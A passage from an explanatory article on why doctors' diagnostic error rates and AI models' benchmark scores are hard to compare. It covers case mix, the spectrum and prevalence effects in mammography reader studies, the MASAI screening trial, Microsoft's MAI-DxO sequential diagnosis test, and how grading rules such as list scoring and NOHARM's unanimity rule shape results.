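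| Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues | English general practice consultations | Missed opportunity, agreed by two reviewers | 4.3% |
| Singh and colleagues | US adults, per year | Missed opportunity | 5.1% |
| Newman-Toker and colleagues | Emergency department visits | Wrong or late diagnosis, avoidable or not | 5.7% |
| Marcin and colleagues | Swiss emergency patients with fever, fainting, abdominal pain or vague symptoms | Discrepancy within 14 days | 8.4% |
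| Ackfeld and colleagues | Swiss emergency patients admitted to medical wards | Discrepancy, with exclusions | 10.1% |
| Fujimori and colleagues | Selected Japanese emergency patients, admitted or transferred | Any changed or absent diagnosis | 13.1% |
| *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* | Medical inpatients | Error found in a record review | 15% |

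Miss rates also vary widely between diseases, which averages like these don't show. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that emergency departments miss 1.5% of heart attacks, 17% of strokes and 56% of spinal abscesses. Estimates for a single disease also depend on the method used, since Lin and colleagues put the miss rate for spinal abscesses at 15.6%.

### Why a model's test score is a different kind of number

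The English 4.3% and Singh's 5.1% look like the same result from two countries. Both concern adults outside hospital, both define error as a missed opportunity, and Singh worked on both. Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues even describe their results as comparable to US estimates. But theirs is a rate per consultation, and Singh's is a rate per adult per year. If an adult sees a general practitioner five times a year and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

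*1 − (1 − 0.043)⁵ = 0.20*

On this assumption, the English rate is about four times the American one. The real difference is probably smaller, because errors may cluster in the same patients, but the two rates don't measure the same thing.

Neither rate can be compared with a model's score on written cases, and neither can the 3.2% from insurance claims. The English study gives an idea of how much the differences matter.

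A written test normally has a diagnosis to find in every case, but 42% of consultations in the English study involved no new diagnosis, so the doctors had none to get wrong. In the remaining consultations, their error rate was 7.4%.

On a test, any answer that doesn't match the key is an error, but the English reviewers also required that, in their judgment, the doctor or someone else had missed a real chance to do better. A stricter standard like this can greatly lower the error rate. In the Swiss study, 42% of first diagnoses differed from the final ones, but only 12.3% differed in a way that mattered.

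The doctors also had to gather the facts, which a written case given to a model usually includes. In 68% of the missed diagnoses in England, part of the problem was the encounter itself, such as a question the doctor didn't ask or a test the doctor didn't order. These differences don't all favor the same side, so adding or subtracting a few points can't correct for them.

Finally, the measured error rate depends on how hard researchers make the test. Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, asked 44 physicians to assess a mannequin with a simulated heart attack. When the "patient" mentioned no prior diagnosis, 95% of the physicians diagnosed the heart attack, but only 65% did when he said that his family doctor suspected a blood clot in the lung. The researchers also cite a study in which actors posed as patients, and doctors provided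 error-free care in 73% of simple cases but only 9% of complicated ones.

Singh's rate is even harder to compare with a test score because it counts errors per adult per year. Calculating that rate for a model would require knowing how often each adult consulted it and about what.

Published rates are good enough to show that misdiagnosis is a big problem. The rate of likely and certain misses in the English study, applied to England's 340 million consultations a year, would mean more than 5 million missed diagnostic opportunities. That is a good reason to look for help, including from software. But a hospital that approved any model with an error rate below 5.7% would be relying on a threshold based largely on ten errors in Spain and 93 discrepancies in Switzerland. It would learn more by giving the model notes from its own ordinary visits, as they stood before the doctor made a diagnosis,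 and following up the patients. Reviewers could then judge the doctors' and the model's diagnoses without knowing which were which.

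## Whether test cases resemble everyday work

Researchers who compare models with doctors usually select the test cases instead of using a random sample of patients. Most patients are easy to assess, and in cancer screening nearly all are healthy, so a test of ordinary cases would need thousands to include a few dozen difficult ones. But the selection can affect whether the models or the doctors appear to make fewer mistakes.

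### How the case mix can reverse a result

An overall error rate is an average across types of case, weighted by how common each type is in the set.

*Overall error rate = share₁ × error rate₁ + share₂ × error rate₂ + …*

A doctor might err on 2% of routine cases and 40% of hard ones, while a model errs on 4% of routine cases and 20% of hard ones.

| Share of hard cases | Doctor's overall error rate | Model's overall error rate |
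|---|---|---|
| 90% (a test) | 0.10 × 2% + 0.90 × 40% = 36.2% | 0.10 × 4% + 0.90 × 20% = 18.4% |
| 5% (a clinic) | 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9% | 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% = 4.8% |

The doctor makes about twice as many errors as the model in the test but fewer than the model in the clinic, although neither one's skill has changed. Their error rates are equal when about 9% of cases are hard.

A researcher can correct for this by weighting the error rate on each type of case by that type's share of the clinic's cases instead of its share of the test. This requires sorting the test cases into types, counting the doctor's and the model's errors on each type, and finding out how common each type is in the clinic. Readers can't make the correction themselves if a paper gives only the overall scores.

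Even with the right data, the result can be very uncertain, because reweighting gives the most weight to the cases that are rarest in the test. A set of 100 cases that is 90% hard contains only ten routine ones, and the doctor and the model may well get all of them right. No errors in ten cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 31%. The researcher would need roughly 1,100 routine cases to have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 2% from one of 4%.

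Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, gave 83 American radiologists test sets of about 110 screening mammograms, which are breast X-rays of women without symptoms. The radiologists decided whether to recall each woman for more tests. They had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 74% on the test sets, compared with 87% and 91% in their ordinary work.

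Part of that gap comes from the reference standard, which was a cancer diagnosis in the clinic but, in the test, an expert panel's opinion about whom to recall. Most of the rest seems to come from the test cases. Miglioretti and colleagues looked up how radiologists, mostly not the ones tested, had originally read the same mammograms in the clinic, and used cancer as the standard for both settings. Sensitivity was similar, at 73–83% in the clinic and 72–83% in the test, but specificity was lower in the clinic (47–62%) than in the test (62–69%). Radiologists at work had recalled around half of the healthy women in these sets, compared with 9% of the healthy women they normally saw.

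The test sets also had a higher share of women with dense breasts, whose mammograms are harder to read. These women made up 60–65% of each test set, compared with 42% of the 373,058 ordinary exams that Miglioretti and colleagues used to measure clinical performance. Reweighting the results by breast density would therefore be fairly easy. Reweighting by how subtle the tumors were would probably matter more, but experts would first have to rate the 2,025 cancers in the ordinary exams too.

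### Clear-cut patients and borderline ones

Cancers range from tumors that almost any radiologist would spot to tumors that hardly any would. A test's measured accuracy therefore depends on which patients researchers include, which is called the spectrum effect. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a diagnostic test can look falsely accurate if researchers try it on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. One of their examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance in the blood that doctors at first hoped would reveal cancer but that proved disappointing.

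A common reason test cases differ from everyday work is that researchers recruit the sick and the healthy separately. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* explains that such studies tend to include people whose condition is more clear-cut than it would be in a clinic, and to leave out those with the vague symptoms that make diagnosis difficult.

The mix of obvious and subtle cancers in a test set can have a large effect on a radiologist's score. In two of Miglioretti's five test sets, experts rated 33% of the cancers as obvious and 13% as subtle. In the other three, 20% were obvious and 33% subtle. A hypothetical radiologist who catches 95% of obvious cancers, 85% of intermediate ones and 50% of subtle ones would have a sensitivity of 84% on the easier sets and 75% on the harder ones. A program that scored 80% on either kind of set would look worse or better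 than this radiologist, depending on which kind the radiologist had read.

The spectrum effect can therefore make human experts look better or worse than they are, depending on whether the test cases are clear-cut or difficult. Researchers often test language models on hard published cases, which presumably make the experts look worse. These cases may also make the model look worse than it is, and the overall scores aren't enough to tell which is affected more.

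### When the disease is rare

Reweighting assumes doctors would do equally well on a given case in a test and at work. The prevalence effect, a tendency to miss a target more often when it is rare, suggests they may not. Psychologists had already found this effect among volunteers searching for objects in laboratory displays. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) looked for it among specialists at work.

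Researchers chose 100 mammograms, 50 showing a cancer and 50 from women who stayed free of cancer for at least two years. Over nine months, they added these to the normal workload of a large academic hospital in Boston under invented names. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing a planted case. Each case went to one radiologist, and the extra cancers raised prevalence only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 mammograms in a single session, knowing it was a study.

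| | At work (about 1% had cancer) | In the laboratory (50% had cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women wrongly recalled | 20% | 27% |

At work, the radiologists missed 15 cancers. In the laboratory, each of those 15 was found by at least one of the six radiologists, and seven were found by all six. The difference in wrong recalls could be due to chance.

Software with a fixed threshold scores an image the same way however rare the disease is. A program that missed 20% of these cancers would therefore miss more than the radiologists did in the laboratory but fewer than they did at work. A reader study, in which professionals judge a prepared set of cases outside their normal work, may not show that advantage if half the patients in it are sick.

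Reweighting can't fix this, because the radiologists' error rates on the same cases differed between the laboratory and work. It can even make matters worse when cancer is rare, because almost all the errors in the overall rate are then false alarms. If 0.3% of women have cancer, reweighting gives an overall error rate of 27% in the laboratory and 20% at work, although the radiologists found far more cancers in the laboratory.

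Evans and colleagues think the main cause is that people become more reluctant to report something they seldom see, but it probably isn't the only cause. In a standard model of detection, each reader has a fixed ability to tell cancer from normal tissue and an adjustable threshold for reporting it. If only the threshold had differed, misses would have risen from 12% to about 17% as false alarms fell from 27% to 20%. Misses rose to 30%, which suggests that the radiologists were also worse at telling cancer from normal tissue while at work, perhaps because of fatigue or interruptions. With only 50 cancers, chance may account for some of the extra misses.

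Earlier laboratory evidence is mixed. Miglioretti and colleagues describe a study in which 14 radiologists read chest images at five levels of prevalence. Their ability to separate normal from abnormal did not change, but they were more confident that an abnormality was present when abnormalities were rarer, which seems to be the opposite of what Evans and colleagues' explanation predicts.

Evans and colleagues concede that their clinical and laboratory settings differed in more than cancer prevalence. They couldn't raise prevalence to 50% in a real clinic without everyone noticing. Lowering it to 0.3% in the laboratory would have required about 16,700 mammograms to include 50 cancers, and each radiologist would have needed 500 hours to read them at the speed of the laboratory session.

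### The same radiologists in two settings

In *The "Laboratory" Effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) found that nine experienced radiologists performed significantly better on average in the clinic than in a test, although the prevalence effect alone would lead them to catch more cancers in the test. The test mixed mammograms they had previously read in the clinic with others that none of them had seen. The radiologists also differed less from one another in the clinic, so a reader study like this one may underestimate the typical doctor and exaggerate the gap between the best and worst.

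Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, suspected that Gur's result arose because the radiologists had software that helped them find abnormalities in the clinic but not in the laboratory. Soh and colleagues kept the information the same in both settings, except in one condition that deliberately left out earlier images. Ten expert readers from a screening service in New South Wales each reread 200 mammograms from their own past work.

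When earlier images were available, the readers' test decisions agreed with their original decisions in the clinic at 0.72 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A second group of experts read one set of images twice under identical conditions and agreed with themselves at only 0.77. Much of the difference between the clinic and the test may therefore arise because people are inconsistent when they read the same image twice.

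Sensitivity tended to be higher in the test than in the clinic, though not significantly. Soh and colleagues treat this as a possible effect of the test setting, but it could also come from how they picked the cases. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which fixes clinical sensitivity on these cases at 50%. Expert readers catch most cancers, so if some of the misses were bad luck, readers seeing the cases again would catch more of the ten they had missed than they would miss of the ten they had caught.

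The laboratory effect, the difference between how professionals perform in a reader study and in practice, is a real concern, but its direction varies between studies. Gur's radiologists did worse in the laboratory, those in Boston missed fewer cancers there, and Soh's did about as well as in practice or slightly better.

A test could misestimate how well people perform at work and still rank them correctly. Miglioretti and colleagues correlated radiologists' performance on the test with their performance at work. Across all the sets, the correlation was 0.15 for sensitivity and 0.14 for specificity, so the test was almost useless for identifying the best radiologists. The correlation for sensitivity reached 0.46 on the sets with fewer cancers and more subtle ones. The true correlations are probably somewhat higher, because clinical sensitivity was measured from an average of only 26 cancers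 per radiologist, which gives a margin of error of about 13 points. Even so, a company that recruits "top" experts by their test scores may not get the people who do best with patients.

### What a test adds and removes

Reader studies differ from practice in several other ways.

| Feature of the test | Effect on the human baseline |
|---|---|
| More hard cases than usual | Too many errors |
| Only clear-cut cases | Too few errors |
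| Disease much more common than usual | Probably too few misses, possibly too many false alarms |
| No earlier images | Probably too many false alarms |
| No colleagues, extra views or further tests | Probably too many errors |
| Unusual time limits, or none | Unknown |
| No consequences for patients | Unknown |
| Doctors know that someone is scoring them | Unknown |

Radiologists at work usually compare a mammogram with the woman's previous one, because a spot that hasn't changed in years is probably harmless. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most studies find that earlier images reduce false alarms without affecting how many cancers radiologists catch. In the Boston experiment, only 46% of the cases included an earlier mammogram. The missing images can't explain why the radiologists performed differently in the laboratory than at work,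 since the cases were the same, but they may have raised false alarms in both settings.

A doctor at work can ask a colleague or order another scan before deciding, but in a test often has to answer immediately. A fairer test would let both the doctor and the model ask for more information, and would count the time and money this takes.

The six Boston radiologists read 100 mammograms in about three hours, or less than two minutes per mammogram. Soh's readers had no time limit. Extra time may help with a subtle tumor, but a long session of test cases may also tire people. It's hard to say whether a study's time limit helped or hurt the doctors unless the study records how long they take both in the test and at work.

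People probably try harder when a patient's life depends on the answer, and Evans and colleagues argue from this that low motivation at work can't explain the missed cancers. But work can also make doctors more reluctant to act on a suspicion. Under Australian standards, radiologists should aim to recall no more than 10% of women at their first screening and 5% at later ones, and a radiologist who wants to stay within those limits may not recall a doubtful case. A test has no such limits, so the same radiologist might recall more women, including more with cancer.

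Human error rates on a test set can differ greatly from those in everyday practice. Health Imaging's *AI proves a qualified second reader for screening mammography* describes a study by Chen and colleagues that used a test set enriched with difficult cases. The AI had a specificity of 89% and a sensitivity of 84%, compared with 76% and 90% for the human readers. A specificity of 76% means wrongly recalling almost a quarter of healthy women, which is too many for a screening service to meet the Australian limits. The AI's 13-point lead in specificity may be real for those cases, but it couldn't be that large in a screening program where radiologists already clear more than 90% of healthy women.

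### Randomized trials in ordinary screening

A randomized trial in a working screening program avoids most of these problems because both groups include the usual mix of women, cancer is as rare as it normally is, and the radiologists' decisions affect real patients.

The Swedish MASAI trial assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software marked suspicious spots for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, written when the final results came out in early 2026, described MASAI as the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results.

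*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports those results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
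|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI support, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI support reduces later diagnoses by 12%. That is too strong. The confidence interval for interval cancers runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, and there were only 82 in one group and 93 in the other. The trial's aim was to check that AI support wasn't more than 20% worse, and it succeeded.

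The improvement in sensitivity is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, the extra 76 cancers would still have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the gain comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers.

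Finding more cancers helps women whose cancers would have become dangerous but harms those whose cancers would never have caused trouble. The evidence is somewhat encouraging, because sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for cancers that hadn't spread into surrounding tissue, which are more likely to be harmless. But two years is too short to tell how many of the extra cancers needed treatment.

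MASAI also provides a better human baseline than any of the reader studies. Pairs of radiologists doing their normal jobs missed 26% of cancers and wrongly recalled 1.5% of healthy women. Not all of the 26% should count as human error, because some of those cancers were invisible at screening or hadn't started to grow. The trial gives no error rate for the software alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

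### AI-drafted reports

The newest evidence on AI-drafted reports is weaker. On November 30, 2026, the medical imaging company Aidoc announced results for First Read, an investigational product that interprets scans and drafts the radiologist's report. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases without knowing which reports were drafted with the AI. They found clinically significant discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports with First Read and 4.4% without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

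That amounts to one fewer important discrepancy per 50 CT scans and one fewer per 67 X-rays. The human baseline looks realistic. *RADAR* (2026), a test of how well models review radiology reports, puts discrepancies at about 3–5% of routine interpretations, and both of Aidoc's rates without AI are in that range.

The reference standard is another radiologist's opinion, and radiologists often disagree about what needs correcting. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed a set of reports, and more than one reviewer supported only about 15% of the corrections to the original reports and 20% of those to AI-written ones. Different reviewers might have given Aidoc quite different rates. Blinding should stop such disagreement from favoring either group, as long as reviewers can't recognize an AI draft by its style.

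The mix of cases could also distort the comparison if radiologists or hospitals chose when to use the drafts. Suppose radiologists have important discrepancies in 2% of easy scans and 12% of hard ones. If hard scans made up 24% of the group without AI and 4% of the group with it, the rates would be 4.4% and 2.4%, the same as Aidoc reported for CT, even if the AI had no effect. Such a large imbalance is unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the difference. The results are preliminary and come from the company that makes the product, so for now they are a good reason to run a trial that assigns cases at random, which would rule out this explanation.

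### Planting known cases

The method used in Boston may be the best compromise for hospitals that can't run a trial of 100,000 women. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely plant cases with known answers in radiologists' normal work as a quality check. A model could read the same cases, and its results could be compared with those of doctors working over the same period who don't know which cases are tests.

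Staff have to invent names and histories for the planted cases, keep the cases out of official records, and add them slowly enough that radiologists don't start expecting more cancer. At the Boston rate of about 11 cases a month, one hospital would need almost four years to collect 500, and the model would be long out of date by then. Several hospitals could collect that many in a few months by pooling their cases.

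## Studies that set physicians against language models

Planting test cases in a doctor's normal work is much easier with scans than with patients who have to answer questions, so most researchers who compare doctors with language models use written cases. They have to decide how much of each case the doctors and the models get to read. An exam question supplies the symptoms, history and test results all at once, whereas a doctor in a clinic who never asks about diet may never learn that the patient eats no fruit.

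### A test that makes both sides ask

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft tried to measure how well doctors and models both gather and interpret facts. They used 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The cases come from teaching conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital, where an expert reasons through a difficult illness in front of colleagues.

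A doctor or model taking the test starts with two or three sentences about the patient, and can then ask questions, order medical tests or commit to one final diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file but releases a finding only in response to a specific request. For example, the test-taker has to name a particular blood test to get a result, because "blood work" is too vague.

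If the published case doesn't mention the test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result. In early trials it answered "not available", which revealed that the request was misdirected. Invented results could also leak the answer, because the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis. A panel of physicians therefore reviewed 508 of its replies. They flagged eight as potential problems but agreed that none revealed the diagnosis.

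A third model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. A 4 means the answer names the right disease but misses a detail that would hardly change the treatment. The grader was OpenAI's o3, which also powered the main version of Microsoft's system, but there is little sign that it favored answers like its own. Microsoft's physicians regraded 112 answers, half of them from doctors, and disagreed with the grader about five. In four of those, they thought the grade was too strict.

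Microsoft's MAI-DxO has a single language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, another picks tests, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch costs and check for inconsistencies. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a patient who kept falling, bruised easily and had bleeding gums. GPT-5 on its own pursued nerve disorders. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

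### Why the doctors' score rose from 20% to 36%

The 2025 study recruited 21 physicians from the US and Britain, with a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions to the same gatekeeper, took about 12 minutes per case and got 19.9% of cases right. The best physician got 41%. MAI-DxO got 80% in a version that limited spending and 85.5% in its most accurate version, which combined the answers of several simulated panels.

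The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, while the headline scores for MAI-DxO cover all 304. This difference didn't favor the system, since models tended to do better on the newer cases. Most of those cases also appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorized answers can't explain much of the result.

Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or online medical sources, mainly because the cases and their answers are published online. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that doctors at work have textbooks and colleagues, and that 21 generalists are too few for broad conclusions. The small sample matters little with a gap this large, because another 21 generalists would be very unlikely to score 80%. The lack of tools is a stronger objection, because the model was trained on a great deal of medical literature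 and it seems fair to let the doctors look things up too.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a newer version of the study in *Science*. It tested the newer MAI-DxO, the tool behind the October announcement mentioned earlier. In this version, physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

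The 14-point difference within the newer paper is a better estimate of what references add than the full 16-point rise from 20% to 36%. Physicians without references also did slightly better in the newer paper than in 2025, so about two of the 16 points must come from something else, such as different doctors or luck. The 14-point estimate holds only if comparable doctors worked on comparable cases with and without references.

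References may also have changed how the doctors worked. Their investigations cost an estimated $4,725 per case when they had references, compared with $2,963 in the 2025 study. Physicians who spent more in 2025 tended to be more accurate, so some of the improvement may have come because the doctors ordered more tests, unless Microsoft also changed its prices.

Internet access brings back the problem that the 2025 rule was meant to prevent. A doctor who finds the published case can read the answer instead of working it out, and the 36% figure would then make doctors look more accurate than they are. The newer models have a similar advantage, because they finished training later and could have seen more of the cases.

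### What the panel of five adds

The machine's scores also changed. The 2025 results used o3, and the 83% in *Science* used GPT-5. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that Microsoft also tried models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best, and that much of the system's improvement came from the underlying models. The figures below, for the 304 published cases, are consistent with this.

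| | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists with references | 36.1% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

MAI-DxO outscored the doctors by 47 points, and GPT-5 alone would have outscored them by 43. The panel mainly saves money on tests.

The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that investigations cost less when the system plans them than when doctors do. That is true of the version with a budget, but the version that scored 83.2% cost about 15% more per case than the doctors. The highest accuracy and the lowest cost therefore came from different versions. Because the doctors were less accurate, they still spent more per correct diagnosis, about $13,100 compared with $6,500 for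 the 83.2% version.

The same results also show a larger lead when one counts errors instead of successes. MAI-DxO was right 2.3 times as often as doctors with references, while the doctors were wrong 3.8 times as often as MAI-DxO.

### Less exotic patients

Dominic King, who leads Microsoft's health unit, told Reuters, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." The stepwise test improves on exam questions in this respect. It is still easier than a clinic in some ways, because the gatekeeper answers in clinical language and without a patient's lapses of memory.

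Every patient in the 304 cases has something wrong, usually something difficult, so the test can't measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease in a healthy person. Doctors would normally send many of these patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues concede that no single doctor could master the whole range. They ask whether to compare such a system with one physician or with a hospital team, but neither version of the study tested a team.

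The *Science* paper partly addresses the choice of cases by adding 325 admission records from a large database of emergency visits. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 80.3% on these records and generalists scored 46.8%. MAI-DxO's lead was 34 points, down from 47 on the original cases, mostly because the doctors did better.

The system's 34-point lead on more typical patients is strong evidence that it is good at this task. The doctors' score is much less useful as an estimate of how often they misdiagnose. It implies an error rate of 53%, while the Swiss study described earlier found a clinically meaningful difference between first and final diagnoses in 12.3% of admitted patients. In practice, emergency doctors can see the patient, ask a colleague and leave a diagnosis open until the next test. Part of the gap may also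 come from the gatekeeper, which probably has to invent more results when working from a hospital record than from a long journal article.

### Physicians from earlier studies

Peter Brodeur and colleagues, including researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, published a comparison in *Science* in April 2026. They gave OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, the available facts of each case at once instead of making it ask for them. Five of their six experiments used written cases, and the sixth used the records of real emergency patients. The scores for the written cases below come from their December 2024 preprint, which tested a preview version of o1.

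| Task | Cases | Model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| List possible diagnoses | 143 published cases | Correct diagnosis on the list in 78% | GPT-4, which did worse |
| Write up the reasoning | 20 teaching cases, four stages each | Perfect marks on 78 of 80 write-ups | Senior physicians, 28 of 80 |
| Decide how to manage the patient | 5 cases | More than 80% of the points | Physicians, 34%, or 41% with GPT-4 |
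| Diagnose and justify the answer | 6 cases | 97% of the points | Physicians, 74%, or 76% with GPT-4 |
| Estimate the probability of disease before and after a test | 5 cases | About as accurate as GPT-4 | 553 clinicians, who often overestimated |
| Diagnose from emergency records | 76 patients | 67.1% at triage, 81.6% at admission | Two physicians, 55.3% and 50.0% at triage, 78.9% and 69.7% at admission |

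In the written experiments, every physician score came from an earlier study that used the same cases. Brodeur and colleagues graded only the model's answers. If the new graders were more lenient than the old ones, the model would look better than it is. Working conditions also differed. In the study that supplied the 74%, physicians had one hour for up to six cases, so some may have rushed.

Lenient grading could hardly explain a gap of around 50 points on the management cases, though it could explain much of a smaller gap. The number of cases is also tiny, and a model that happens to do well on five cases might do much worse on five others.

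The emergency experiment addresses these objections best. Two attending physicians in internal medicine read the same records as the model, and other physicians graded all the answers without knowing who had written them. The two physicians and the model each made a diagnosis at three points, from triage, when few facts were available, to hospital admission. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) fairly summarizes the whole study as showing that the model matched and often outperformed doctors.

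The model's lead was small. At triage, it was correct for 51 of the 76 patients, and the two physicians were correct for 42 and 38. At admission, the model was correct for 62 and the physicians for 60 and 53. The model beat the better physician by nine patients at triage and two at admission, while the physicians differed by seven at admission. A third physician might easily have beaten the model.

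At triage, the model led the better of the two physicians by 12 points on 76 patients. If the model and the physician had each diagnosed a separate sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 15 points. The real margin is probably smaller because they diagnosed the same patients, but the lead could still be due to chance. The model's lead over the other physician is less likely to be due to chance.

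The choice of experts is another weakness, because internists spend much of their time on patients already in hospital, and an emergency physician might do better with a triage note. But emergency physicians at triage are mostly trying to work out who can't safely wait, so a model could name the eventual diagnosis more often than they do and still be worse at spotting a patient who is about to collapse.

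epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians, concludes that such models may now give high-quality second opinions, especially early on when there is little information, but should only assist doctors until researchers test them on patients as they arrive. That seems a reasonable reading of the emergency data. The records were old, and nobody acted on the model's advice.

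### Credit for long answers

A list of possible diagnoses usually counts as correct if the right disease is anywhere on it, so a longer list has a better chance. Suppose two equally good doctors both accurately estimate that a patient has a 45% chance of having disease A, 15% for B, 10% for C, 6% for D and 4% for E. If one lists only A and B while the other lists all five, the first has a 60% chance of being counted correct and the second has an 80% chance.

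In Brodeur's preprint, the model's first diagnosis was correct in 52% of the published cases, and its list included the correct diagnosis in 78%. Its error rate is therefore 48% if only the first answer counts and 22% if the whole list counts. Limiting both doctors and models to five diagnoses helps make the comparison fair, but a doctor who lists only two still gives up chances to include the correct one.

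Longer explanations can also earn higher marks. The write-up experiment scored notes on how fully they set out the reasoning behind a diagnosis. Doctors often leave out reasoning that their colleagues would take for granted, while a chatbot tends to spell everything out. This probably explains some of the difference between 78 and 28 perfect scores. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that the model's tendency to be wordy may have raised some of its scores.

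List scoring is reasonable when a doctor asks a model what else an illness could be, because a list of five is useful and the doctor can dismiss the unlikely ones. The model's first choice matters much more if it is going to act alone, and every wrong item on its list may then lead to a needless test. Researchers should use the score that fits the intended job and report how long each side's answers were.

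Microsoft's test accepts only one final diagnosis. An answer that adds an unrelated disease to the correct one scores a 3, which counts as wrong, so MAI-DxO's lead can't come from listing more possibilities. It might come partly from requesting more information, but those requests add to its measured cost.

In the NOHARM study, Wu and colleagues graded plans for 100 referred patients. The overall score penalizes inappropriate recommendations, but plans still score higher when they state appropriate ones in full. For example, if the specialists considered eight actions necessary and a doctor's short note names five and implies two more, a strict grader gives credit for 63% of the actions and a lenient one for 88%. A model that spells out all eight gets 100% from both. Wu and colleagues found that their automated grader often missed implied actions, so part of the models' lead over the physicians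 may be a difference in writing style.

### How NOHARM counts severe errors

NOHARM's grading of harm is unusually thorough. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions across the 100 cases, for 12,747 ratings in all. They also rated how badly each possible error could hurt the patient.

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians called it severe, which keeps the count low. If each physician independently has a 70% chance of calling a borderline error severe, all three will do so only 34% of the time (0.7³), while at least two will do so 78% of the time. A majority rule would have produced higher rates of severe error from the same plans. The choice of rule matters little for ranking the models, but it is a good reason not to compare their severe error rates of 2.9% to 24.6% with a harm rate from another study.

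In the first version of the paper, from December 2025, 76.6% of the errors were omissions. This fits the 37% for doing nothing, since a blank plan can do harm only by omission. The best model's 2.9% means it avoided most of this harm and added little of its own. The worst model's 24.6% was only about a third lower than the figure for a blank plan.

The range covers models alone, so it doesn't establish how often the 101 physicians made severe errors. In the randomized study, models did better on the overall score, but a doctor who leaves out many moderately useful steps can score lower than a model while making fewer severe errors. A direct comparison of danger would require the physicians' severe error rate on the same cases, from the same grader and under the same unanimity rule. The 37% for doing nothing can't replace that rate, since no doctor in the study handed in a blank plan by design.

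### Questions that generalists had passed on

NOHARM uses questions that primary care doctors had referred to specialists, which puts generalists in particular at a disadvantage. The set would almost never include a question that generalists find easy and models find hard, because no doctor would have referred it. If a clinic instead collected the questions on which a model was least certain, generalists might well outperform the models.

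The bias is probably only partial. Each referral came from one doctor, and many of the 101 physicians in the study might have known the answer. Some doctors also refer patients for reassurance, or because the patient asks. But the physicians were working on questions that at least one of their peers had been unable to answer or had worried about, and the questions were not similarly selected to be hard for models.

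The original doctors' decision to refer was also sensible, because recognizing that they need help and getting it is part of how generalists avoid errors. They probably get less credit for this on a test that requires a complete management plan than they would from a patient.

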